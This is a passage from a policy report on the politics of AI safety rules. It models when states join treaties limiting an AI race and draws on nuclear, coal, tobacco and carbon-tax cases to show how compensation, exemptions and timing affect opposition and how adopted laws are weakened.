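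When *d* is 0.1, the leader needs concessions worth more than 0.08. The follower gains 0.73 from the agreement, so it can give up this much and still benefit. For example, it could offer trade benefits that raise the agreement's value to 1.10 for the leader and lower it to 0.90 for the follower. But if the follower catches up under the treaty, each side will have an even chance of winning, and racing will be worth only 0.675 to either of them. The follower could then stop the concessions, and the leader would accept an agreement worth 1 rather than race. A leader that foresees this will refuse to sign, because racing now is worth 1.08 to it. So the concessions would have to come early, or in a form that the follower can't take back.

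The result also depends heavily on beliefs about the danger. If the leader puts *d* at 0.1, evidence that convinces it the true figure is 0.2 would be as good as a concession, and the follower could not withdraw it later. Finke similarly argues that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. He notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher.

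Aarne and Petrie chose values like these by judgement. They set *W* at 1.5, between the values for states that hardly care about gaining more and states that want as much as they can get. For the latter, *W* could be anywhere from 2 to 10. They based *d* on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and raised it to 10 per cent because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous. If *W* were 2 instead of 1.5, the leader would need concessions even when *d* was 0.3.

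A state that has joined also has to decide whether to cheat. With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 0.1, it is better off cheating only if that gives it more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If inspectors catch cheating quickly, the other side can respond before it has fallen far behind, and the cheating state's chance of winning stays closer to 50 per cent.

The simplification leaves out several things that could change the answer:

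- **Losing may be better than catastrophe.** Most governments would rather be weaker than a rival than see everyone die. If losing is worth 0.3, the leader's value of racing at *d* = 0.2 rises from 0.96 to 1.008, and it no longer joins.
- **A winner could slow down.** A state with a big enough lead could spend some of it on safety, which would lower *d* and make racing more attractive.
- **Cheating comes in degrees.** Refusing one inspection is different from training a banned model in secret, and an agreement might survive the former.
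- **Governments face opposition at home.** An agreement worth 1 to a country may still cost its chipmakers billions of dollars, and they may persuade its leaders to refuse.
- **There are more than two states.** A country outside the agreement might catch up while its members hold back.

The rule is therefore better for working out what would change a government's mind than for predicting whether it will sign.

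### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Its representative at the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mines. The authority would have wide inspection powers, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

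The Soviet Union proposed the opposite, that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss controls. It also insisted on keeping its veto. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

The rule about joining predicts that the leader will be reluctant and the follower keen, but in this case the leader made the offer and the follower refused. The rule probably fails here because it assumes an equal agreement. Baruch's terms would have stopped the Soviet programme while the Americans still had their bombs, and even after giving them up, the Americans would have known how to make more.

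Fearon and Powell's argument explains the case better, because neither country could trust the other to disarm if it gave up its own source of power first. The dispute over the veto fits Krasner's argument, and Soviet leaders' fear that inspectors would spy fits Coe and Vaynman's. Because the case fits all these theories, it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Stalin had also ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, so he might have refused any terms.

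The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, succeeded with openly unequal terms, and nearly every country has joined it. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got a right to civilian nuclear technology, a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either.

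Coe and Vaynman's theory helps explain why so many states accepted the inspections. A country without nuclear weapons has no arsenal for inspectors to expose. West Germany and Japan still worried that inspectors would learn their industrial secrets. To reassure countries like these, President Lyndon Johnson offered in 1967 to open American civilian nuclear facilities to inspectors too. Compliance with an AI treaty would be harder to inspect, because the secrets that matter most are inside the data centres that inspectors would need to check.

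Nobody could enforce the five nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. Each had a hostile neighbour and probably valued the bomb more than most countries did. The treaty's large membership may also overstate its effect, since many members had neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons.

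A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Such a clause makes it safer to join, because a country that sees a rival pulling ahead can leave, but it also weakens confidence in the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. For an AI treaty, he recommends four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. A longer notice period could let a country outside the treaty overtake its members before they were free to respond.

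### States outside the lead

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning an AI race, but joining an agreement to prevent one could still stop them from building their own AI industries. They might then have to depend on foreign companies whose governments could cut off their access. They could also lose influence, because the leading states would probably write the rules.

How much power a government would lose depends partly on the size of model that an agreement covers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals that set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ computing operations in training. A threshold of 10²⁴ would not affect a country that planned to train a national model with 5 × 10²³ operations, but a threshold of 10²³ would. Some proposals would reserve the largest models for a single international laboratory. A country with no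 say in running that laboratory would lose any chance of building such models itself.

Scholefield and colleagues instead propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of the largest models and have the authority to pause their development. They list institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A country without one would have to accept the judgement of other countries' experts or pay for its own.

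Many of these countries have had little part in AI diplomacy so far. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that a hundred other states belonged to none. Chesterman criticises writers who discuss what "we" should do about AI, because the states and companies with the power to act may have little reason to do so.

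A country that stays out of the agreement can also free-ride on a slowdown, and it may attract companies that want to avoid the limits. The leading countries therefore have a reason to offer it something to join.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposed a bargain in which member countries would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 programme to share civilian nuclear technology. The benefits in proposals like this can be money, access to finished models, or the chips and training that a country needs to build its own.

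These benefits differ in how easily the leading states could take them back. Say a country would have to give up a national AI programme worth $1 billion a year, and the leading states offer free access to their models, worth $1.5 billion a year. If the country thinks there is an even chance that the leading states will cut off its access, the offer is worth $750 million a year and it should refuse. A data centre on its own territory might be worth $1.1 billion a year but be a better offer, because foreign governments could not easily take it away. It would lose that advantage if its chips needed regular foreign approval to keep working.

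Aarne and Petrie mention a way to give weaker states more security. If the chips' software needed the approval of several states, those states could refuse to renew their approval until the leaders shared more of the benefits or accepted stricter safety rules. The leaders would have to grant them this power, but might do so if they needed the states' help, for example if one of the states made equipment essential to chip factories.

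Governments may find it easier to agree on sharing before anyone knows which country will gain the most. The American lead already makes agreement harder, although nobody knows how long that lead will last.

### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on what it may build. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry still called it AI (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

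An incident channel is a natural place to start because it takes very little power from either country. It could also keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But a channel works only if both sides agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that on 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described plans for the channel without saying whether it was working.

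Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Such exchanges would be somewhat riskier for each country than a phone line, because a good test for dangerous abilities can reveal what a country's own models can do.

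Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the incident channel were not yet settled.

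These positions are to be expected from a leader and a follower, since the leader would lose more under joint limits. But Xi asked for coordination rather than a binding limit, so his words are weak evidence of what he would sign. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to minimum guardrails for AI safety. That claim needs better confirmation, given what Trump said about global rules on the same day. BigGo Finance also reported that the United States had tightened its chip export controls just before the meeting, which would make it harder for China to catch up.

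The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to hold talks. Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Both views fit the rule about joining, because a confident leader risks little by talking but expects to gain less from a treaty. The two presidents were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

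## Reducing opposition through compensation, exemptions and timing

A government that expects resistance to a safety measure can pay those who stand to lose from it, exempt them, delay the start, offer them something else they want, recruit enough allies to outweigh them, or go ahead and fight them. AI laws are too new to show which of these works best, so the better evidence comes from policies on coal mining and tobacco farming, and from car bans and carbon taxes.

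### Paying the people who lose

In October 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions and mining companies to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. About 1,677 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners who were over 48 or had 25 years' service could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year they had worked, and retraining. The government promised €250 million in support and investment for the mining areas up to 2027, about €149,000 for each lost job.

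Bolet, Green and González-Eguino studied how these areas voted in the general election of April 2019. They compared 108 mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, using results from five elections since 2008. The Socialists' share of the vote rose by about 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others. The gap between the two groups had been steady before 2019, which makes it more likely that the agreement caused the change.

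Parties usually lose votes where people lose jobs, but here the party that closed the mines gained votes. The study compared mining towns with towns that had no mines to close, not with mining towns that got no money, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the payments. The gain was no larger where miners made up more of the population, so cheques to individual miners were probably not the main reason for it.

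Spain's miners were also in a weak position. They depended on state aid, and the European Union required uncompetitive mines that received it to close by the end of 2018. Coal's share of Spanish electricity fell from 14.3 per cent in 2018 to 2.8 per cent in 2022, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *From phasing-out to phasing-in*. Nvidia and the leading AI developers are growing quickly, so they would probably demand much more than a declining industry did.

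The American tobacco buyout of 2004 compensated people for losing a legal privilege. Federal quotas had limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, which made a quota valuable to its owner. Congress abolished the quotas and paid owners and growers about $9.6 billion over ten years, using money raised from tobacco manufacturers and importers (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Capehart (2005), in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*, called the buyout the most significant tobacco legislation in over 50 years.

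Under the *Fair and Equitable Tobacco Reform Act of 2004*, quota owners got $7 for each pound of their 2002 quota. The government paid in annual instalments from 2005 to 2014, according to the Social Security Administration's *Tobacco Transition Payment Program (TTPP) or The Tobacco Buyout* (2023). An owner with 10,000 pounds would get $70,000, or $7,000 a year.

The formula avoided some of the usual obstacles to compensation. Official records showed who owned quota and how much, so owners could hardly exaggerate their losses. Manufacturers, who stood to gain from cheaper American tobacco, paid for the buyout. But passing the law took more than compensation. The idea of a buyout was not new, but it gained momentum after a presidential commission and Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, endorsed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

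The buyout is also limited evidence about safety rules, because tobacco farmers were paid for giving up price support, not for accepting a health measure. The Senate had combined the buyout with a plan to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco products, but the final law left that plan out. Congress did not give the agency this power until 2009.

Compensation for a limit on computing power could use a similar formula. The government might pay a fixed sum for each megawatt of data centre capacity under construction on a certain date. The date should be earlier than the announcement of the limit, or developers could start building just to claim the money.

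### Milan's banned cars

In July 2018 the centre-left mayor of Milan, Giuseppe Sala, announced a weekday ban on older, more polluting cars across most of the city. Colantone, Di Lonardo and colleagues surveyed 1,073 car owners there in January 2021 for *The Political Consequences of Green Policies* (2023). Owners of banned cars reported a median loss of €3,750, about 17 per cent of a typical resident's annual income before tax.

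Colantone and colleagues found that the ban made owners of banned cars about 13.5 percentage points more likely to vote in May 2019 for Lega, a right-wing populist party that opposed it. In the whole sample, 24.4 per cent voted for Lega. Diesel owners might differ politically from petrol owners, and owners of older cars from owners of newer ones. To account for this, the researchers measured the gap in Lega voting between diesel and petrol owners whose cars met the Euro 4 emissions standard, where the ban covered only diesels. They compared it with the same gap among owners of slightly newer Euro 5 cars, which the city still allowed.

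The owners seem to have objected to paying for cleaner air that everyone would breathe. They tended to think the government should spread such costs across all residents through taxes, and they had not turned against environmental policy in general.

The city gave some owners money towards a replacement car, a bicycle or public transport. The average payment was €2,328 in 2019 (62 per cent of the median loss) and €3,557 in 2020 (95 per cent). Compensated owners were no more likely to switch to Lega than owners of cars the city still allowed.

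The dates weaken this evidence for compensation. Applications opened in April 2019, less than two months before the vote, and at first only to people on low incomes. The survey counted anybody who had received money by January 2021, so it may include people who were paid a year after they voted. Those payments could have changed their votes only if they expected the money. People who trusted the city may also have been both more likely to apply and less likely to vote for Lega. Colantone and colleagues caution that they can't show the payments caused the difference.

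### Why rebates to everyone did little

Canada and Switzerland tried to make carbon taxes popular by returning money to the public. *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the tax and rebate were introduced in 2019, and ran a large survey in Switzerland. In both countries, few people knew about the rebates, and people substantially underestimated how much they received.

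The Swiss get their carbon tax rebate as a discount on their health insurance premiums, which is easy to miss. But when Mildenberger and colleagues told people the true amount of their rebate, support for the tax rose only modestly in Switzerland and may have fallen in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. People's views of the rebates followed their party loyalties more than an informed judgment of whether they gained.

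In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have raised both the carbon tax and its rebate. The 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing*, a policy brief based on the study, did not rule out that support would grow later. Canada stopped charging consumers its carbon tax in April 2025.

| | Who received money | Could they see what they lost? | What happened |
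|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish coal | Miners and mining towns | Yes, their jobs and mines | The governing party gained about 1.8 points |
| US tobacco | Quota owners and growers | Yes, quota on official records | Congress ended the quotas |
| Milan | Owners of banned cars who applied | Yes, the value of their cars | Recipients did not shift to Lega |
| Carbon rebates | Households in general | Only roughly, through higher prices | Little or no rise in support |

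Targeting compensation can greatly increase what each loser receives. A budget of $1 billion would give 40 million people $25 each, or 2,000 people $500,000 each. Someone who stood to lose $100,000 would hardly notice the first payment but would come out far ahead with the second. With a general rebate, people also have to work out whether they gained. A driver sees the price of fuel every week and may not connect it with a deposit in her bank account or a lower insurance bill.

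These four cases suggest that an "AI dividend" for every citizen would be a poor way to reduce opposition from a chipmaker or the builders of a cancelled data centre. They don't prove that targeting caused the better results, because the studies measured different things and the groups that received targeted payments were small.

### Exempting some of the losers

An exemption can remove an opponent without costing the government money. The $500 million revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit law leave most start-ups with little reason to oppose those laws.

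However, each exemption means that fewer companies bear the cost. Milan's car owners resented being a small group who paid for a benefit to the whole city. A law that covers five AI developers gives them a similar complaint, and five companies can organise against it more easily than 500 could.

An exemption can also fail to cover some dangerous models. For example, a revenue threshold for audits would exempt a start-up that had no revenue but had spent $2 billion of its investors' money training a model as capable as those of the leading companies. That model could do just as much harm as theirs.

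A threshold based on computing power would cover that start-up, but it becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, this means:

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years |
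|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slower rate, a law with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss an equally capable model trained with less computation a year later. A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve, but companies dislike giving it that power. California's legislators removed a similar power from SB 53 while narrowing the bill to reduce opposition.

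A cheap screening test could make exemptions safer. If every developer had to test its models for dangerous abilities at a cost of $50,000, and only those whose models failed had to pay for a $20 million audit, most small companies would still avoid the main cost. But the test would have to be good enough to catch a dangerous model, and developers might try to train their models to pass it.

### Phasing the measure in

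A later start makes a measure cheaper for those who lose from it. Suppose an audit costs a company $20 million a year indefinitely, and the company values costs a year away at 10 per cent less than the same costs today. Delaying the audit by a year reduces the present value of its costs from $200 million to $180 million.

- Audits that begin today: $20 million ÷ (1 − 0.9) = $200 million
- Audits that begin in three years: $200 million × 0.9³ ≈ $146 million

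The three-year delay cuts the company's loss by about a quarter. It also gives the company time to hire staff, and a trial during that period could show some firms that they have less to lose than they feared.

Milan's car ban suggests that delaying a measure does little to reduce opposition from people who already know they will lose from it. The city gave owners of banned cars 50 days of access in the first year and did not ban Euro 4 diesels until October 2019, but the owners of those diesels had already shifted towards Lega in May.

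A delay also leaves the public unprotected for longer. If a rule would prevent $500 million of harm a year, starting it three years later allows $1.5 billion of harm, while the delay in the example saves each company only about $54 million. Legislators could reduce this harm by delaying only the expensive duties. For example, developers could start reporting serious incidents at once and have two years to prepare for audits.

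The European Union's AI Act phased in its rules, giving developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance. This spared companies an immediate overhaul of their products, but it also delayed the rules for models people were already using.

### Trading the measure for something else

Those who lose from a measure may accept it in return for something other than money. An AI developer might agree to audits if passing them gave it some protection from lawsuits. Suppose the audit costs $20 million a year, the developer expects to pay $60 million a year in damages, and the protection would halve those damages. The developer would save $30 million a year in damages and be $10 million better off after paying for the audit.

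People injured by the model would then receive $30 million less. The developer would also have less reason to prevent injuries, since it would pay for only half of them. A thorough audit might make up for this, but a superficial one would leave the public with more dangerous models and less compensation. A legislature could limit the risk by removing the protection from any developer that hides information from its auditor.

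An early version of California's SB 813 offered developers a deal of this kind, but a later version dropped it. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing, which is easier than passing an outside audit. Developers have asked Congress for relief from state laws in return for federal duties.

Governments could also offer access to public computing power as part of a deal. Barnett recommends that they restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage these buyers to rent computing power remotely, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres that governments can track. Start-ups and universities would lose the option of owning chips, but cheap access to a public data centre could make up for that and would also keep the chips where inspectors can find them.

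SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The cluster would benefit start-ups and researchers, but it would not compensate them for a loss, because the law does not stop anyone from buying chips.

### Building a larger coalition

Compensation may work better when people trust whoever negotiated it for them. In Spain, the Socialists gained more votes in Asturias, where 31 per cent of mining workers belonged to a union, than in León and Teruel, where about 20 per cent did. The unions had helped to negotiate the agreement and held local meetings to explain it. This evidence is only suggestive, because something else about Asturias could explain the difference, but it fits what the negotiators reported. The unions and the companies wanted the mines to close later, but they respected the minister for being open about her timetable.

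Milan, by contrast, began enforcing its ban before owners could apply for compensation. The city announced the ban in July 2018, approved a compensation scheme in December, started enforcement in February 2019 and opened applications in April, so owners had about nine months to get angry before they could apply.

A government planning a computing limit could negotiate with construction unions before announcing it, as Spain did with coal miners' unions. If the limit cancelled a data centre that would have employed 1,500 builders, compensating them at the Spanish rate of €149,000 a job would cost about €224 million. Builders might accept less, because they can usually find another site more easily than coal miners can find another industry.

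Neighbouring businesses and local governments would lose too. In surveys of coal regions in the United States and India, Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley found that people preferred spending on the whole community to payments for the affected workers alone. A town that had counted on a data centre might similarly want money for other employers.

Workers displaced by AI lose from AI itself, not from the safety measure. Supporting them could win allies for the measure, but it would not satisfy the companies that oppose it. It is also hard to decide who qualifies. Quota records settled that question for tobacco, but no official record can show whether a translator lost clients to AI, a cheaper competitor or a recession.

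### Accepting the fight

Sometimes it is better to fight a rule's opponents than to compensate them. Suppose a rule would be worth $500 million to the public. It has a 60 per cent chance of passing if the developers fight it and a 90 per cent chance if the public agrees to compensate them, with payment due only if the rule passes.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected gain to the public |
|---|---|---|
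| Fight | 0.6 × $500 million | $300 million |
| Pay $100 million | 0.9 × ($500 million − $100 million) | $360 million |
| Pay $200 million | 0.9 × ($500 million − $200 million) | $270 million |

The public should pay up to about $167 million and fight if the developers demand more. By the same reasoning, the public is better off with a 60 per cent chance of the full rule than with an exemption that would remove half of the rule's benefits.

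Milan also shows that people who lose from a policy, even when angry, do not always hurt the government that imposed it. Colantone and colleagues found no clear effect of the ban on votes for Sala's Democratic Party. Only 3 per cent of the people who switched to Lega had left the Democratic Party, while about half had left small parties. Sala won re-election in 2021. A government risks less by angering people who were not going to vote for it anyway, though that does not help if the losers can persuade a governor to use a veto.

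### What governments have tried for AI

| Offer | Whom it might satisfy | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Start-ups and their investors | In force in California; also part of the Illinois law |
| Legal protection in return for audits | Developers | California considered it; Texas offers a defence for companies' own testing |
| Grace period | Developers and their customers | The European Union has used one |
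| Public computing access | Start-ups and universities | California is planning a cluster, but not in return for a limit on chips |
| Support for displaced workers | Unions | Not part of the frontier AI laws in California, New York or Illinois |

Only the revenue threshold has been tested much against organised opposition. Raising SB 53's threshold did not win over the main trade associations, some of which represent companies far above it, but it may have kept start-ups from opposing the bill.

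### Acting before people know who will lose

Uncertainty about who will lose can make a measure either harder or easier to agree on. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters reject a reform that would benefit most of them because too many expect to lose. This is a reason to run a trial before seeking agreement, so that people can see whether they would gain or lose. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that rivals may be able to agree to share power only before they know who will win.

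MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China, if they were racing to build superintelligence, could agree beforehand that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that each country would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

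The argument depends on how much each country values extra power. Suppose each values a share of power at the square root of its size, so that the first tenth is worth much more than the last. Suppose also that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China has 20 per cent, and that they agree to divide power in those proportions.

| | Value of the agreed share | Value of racing |
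|---|---|---|
| United States | √0.8 = 0.89 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 |
| China | √0.2 = 0.45 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 |

Before the race, both countries prefer the agreement. But if the United States has already won, it can keep everything, worth 1, and will refuse an agreement worth 0.89. If every extra share of power is equally valuable, the agreement and the race are worth the same even before the race. A country that cares mainly about dominating the other would rather race.

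The two theories differ most in what happens without an agreement. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, people can keep their present incomes by voting no, so the reform is the gamble. In a race to superintelligence, carrying on is the gamble, and the agreement is the safer choice. The models also make different assumptions about what people know and how they decide:

| | Reform that voters block | Agreement that rivals accept |
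|---|---|---|
| Who knows the outcome in advance | Some people are sure to win, so the rest have poor odds | Nobody is sure to win |
| Attitude to risk | People care only about their average gain | A sure share is worth more than an equal chance of everything |
| Payment | The losers get nothing | Both sides get a share |
| After people learn who wins | Support grows | The winner no longer wants to share |

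Compensation can make a reform less risky for voters. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, 60 of 100 people gain 0.2 each and 40 lose 0.2 each. If each winner gave up 0.133, that would cover the losers' losses and still leave each winner with a gain of 0.067, so nobody would have a reason to vote no. But after the reform, the 60 winners could outvote the 40 losers and stop paying.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal has a more extreme form of the same weakness, because a country with superintelligence might be able to ignore any promise. They accept that it is very hard to make such promises credible and suggest that AI could help. Optimism could also prevent a deal. If both countries think they have a 75 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 56 per cent of the power (since √0.56 is about 0.75), and no division can give them both that much.

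The argument about early agreement also applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse think almost everyone in the United States would now agree that no small group should be able to seize control of the government. As it becomes clearer who might gain such power from AI, those people will have more reason to resist limits on that power. A government could therefore set rules early about who may control the most powerful AI systems. It could run trials of rules whose costs companies overestimate.

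### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives another reason for acting early. The institute favours an international halt to frontier AI development, but *The Closing Window* asks the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI later if they decided they had to.

Barnett describes an international system in which states would ban training above a certain amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and restrict research that made the limit ineffective. He lists 15 developments that could make this system much harder to run and considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, because people could copy it and run it on a few chips. Even if a developer kept such a model private and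 later deleted it, other countries could not be sure that no copies remained.

Opposition could also grow while a government waits. As companies, armies and households come to depend on AI, more people would lose from a limit on it, and investors would lose more money. If data centres built for larger training runs are worth $100 billion today and a limit would halve their value, full compensation would cost $50 billion. If investors build another $100 billion of them before the government acts, that cost would double.

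Barnett wants governments to locate existing chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how people use chips, require developers to report on dangerous abilities, and build trust between the United States and China. He doesn't ask governments to stop AI development now, and he expects these steps to cost relatively little.

Whether steps that would let governments restrain AI later are worth the cost depends on how likely governments are to need them. Suppose the steps cost $20 billion and would save $500 billion if governments later had to restrain AI and could not have done so without them. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the steps are worth $50 billion. If it is 2 per cent, they are worth only $10 billion and governments should not take them. The costs would also fall unevenly. Limits on selling chips to small buyers might cost the public little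 but still give a chip seller good reason to object.

Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. But the same argument could justify acting early in any year. It is strongest for steps that are cheap and easy to undo, such as a register of large groups of chips, and weaker for a costly limit on training, where waiting a year might show whether the danger is real and who would pay.

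### Lost power and rewards for resistance

A payment today cannot compensate developers for a licensing agency's later decisions, so limiting the agency's power may do more to reduce their opposition. The law could set a 30-day deadline for decisions, list the grounds for refusing a license, and let developers appeal to a court. But if the law treats a missed deadline as approval, an understaffed agency will let through models that nobody has examined.

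Paying opponents can also encourage more opposition. Suppose two developers each face $50 million in costs from a new rule. One complies, while the other threatens to leave the state and receives a $30 million tax credit. When the next rule comes, both have a reason to threaten to leave.

A fixed formula like the one for tobacco reduces this problem, because a company gets the same payment whether or not it complains. But it also pays people who would never have opposed the rule. If a rule costs each of 200 start-ups $2 million, full compensation comes to $400 million, even if the only serious opponent is an investor who would lose $80 million.

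## Protecting a measure after it is adopted

A company that fails to stop a safety law can still try to weaken it. Suppose a new law makes a developer pay $20 million a year for audits. A campaign with an even chance of delaying the audits by a year is worth $10 million to the developer, which can run another the next year. Meanwhile, many of the people who wanted the law have stopped keeping track of it.

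Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* describes this pattern in American reforms that take benefits from an organised group to help the general public. One of its cases is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. At the time, even six in ten Republican voters wanted tighter regulation of banks. But the Act left many details to agencies, and 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it in the first three months of 2011. By September 2013, 280 of the Act's deadlines for new rules had passed, and the agencies had missed 61 per cent of them.

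### How opponents weaken a law

| Channel | What happens | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The duties start later, and a new legislature may cancel them first | Officials miss a deadline for rules or standards that companies need |
| Narrow guidance | An agency defines a term so that the law reaches few companies | A draft definition leaves out a product that the sponsors meant to include |
| Underfunding | The regulator cannot check who complies | Its duties grow but its budget does not |
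| Litigation | A court blocks the law, or companies wait for a ruling before complying | A trade association asks a court to suspend the law before it starts |
| Staffing | The people in charge do not enforce the law | The top post stays empty or goes to an opponent of the law |
| Repeal | The legislature removes the law | Legislators attach the repeal to a bill that has to pass, such as a budget |

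Underfunding a measure can weaken it as much as changing its text. Suppose a reporting duty costs a company $500,000 a year and the fine for ignoring it is $1 million. If the regulator checks every company each year, complying is cheaper. If it can afford to check only two companies in five, the expected fine falls to $400,000, and a company that cares only about money will ignore the duty. Republicans in Congress refused to give large budget increases to the agencies implementing Dodd-Frank, a tactic that Patashnik and Zelizer consider largely invisible to the public.

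Outright repeal is less common. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research that found a federal spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. The chance is higher when the balance of parties in Congress has changed since the programme began. The 1 per cent figure is only a rough guide for AI laws, which are not spending programmes. Companies may not want repeal, because a weak law can protect them from public demands for a stronger one.

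### Airline deregulation and the 1996 farm law

*Reforms at Risk* (Eric Patashnik, 2008) follows six American reforms after enactment, and Kamarck's *Reinventing Reform* reviews the results. Airline deregulation and a trading system for the pollution that causes acid rain lasted. Congress repealed an expansion of Medicare almost immediately, after wealthier pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had. Legislators slowly eroded the 1986 tax reform, making more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005.

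Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes the politics that produced the old policy. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way an adopted policy creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it survives.

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, protected American airlines from competition. Congress then ended the protection and scheduled the board's abolition, so airlines that wanted the old system back soon had no agency to lobby. According to *Creating Competitive Markets* (Landy and Levin, 2007), Pan Am and Eastern, which had political influence but could not compete, went out of business. Low-cost airlines such as Southwest and JetBlue grew, and older ones such as United and Delta came to see competition as better for them. United later failed to get a government-backed loan, even with help from the Speaker of the House.

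The 1996 farm law ended subsidies that rose when crop prices fell and replaced them with fixed payments that would shrink each year. The payments started at $5.6 billion and totaled about $36 billion over seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Economic Relief and Policy Issues in the 106th Congress*. *US Agricultural Policies Since 1995* explains that farm groups hesitated but then supported the law because crop prices were high in 1996, so the old subsidies would have paid less.

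Prices then fell, and Congress added emergency payments on top of the fixed ones. The emergency payments were about half the size of the fixed payments in 1998 and about equal to them in each of the next three years. In 2002 Congress made price-linked payments a regular part of farm policy again. The Los Angeles Times (2002) called the new bill a tribute to the farm lobby's influence, although fewer than 2 per cent of Americans lived on farms.

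| | Airline deregulation | 1996 farm law |
|---|---|---|
| Old agency | Congress abolished it | The Agriculture Department kept its role |
| Who gained from the reform | Passengers, and airlines that could compete | Taxpayers, who each stood to save little |
| Investments that relied on it | New route networks and business strategies | Few, apart from farmers' new choice of crops |
| When business was bad | Weak airlines failed | Farmers received emergency payments |

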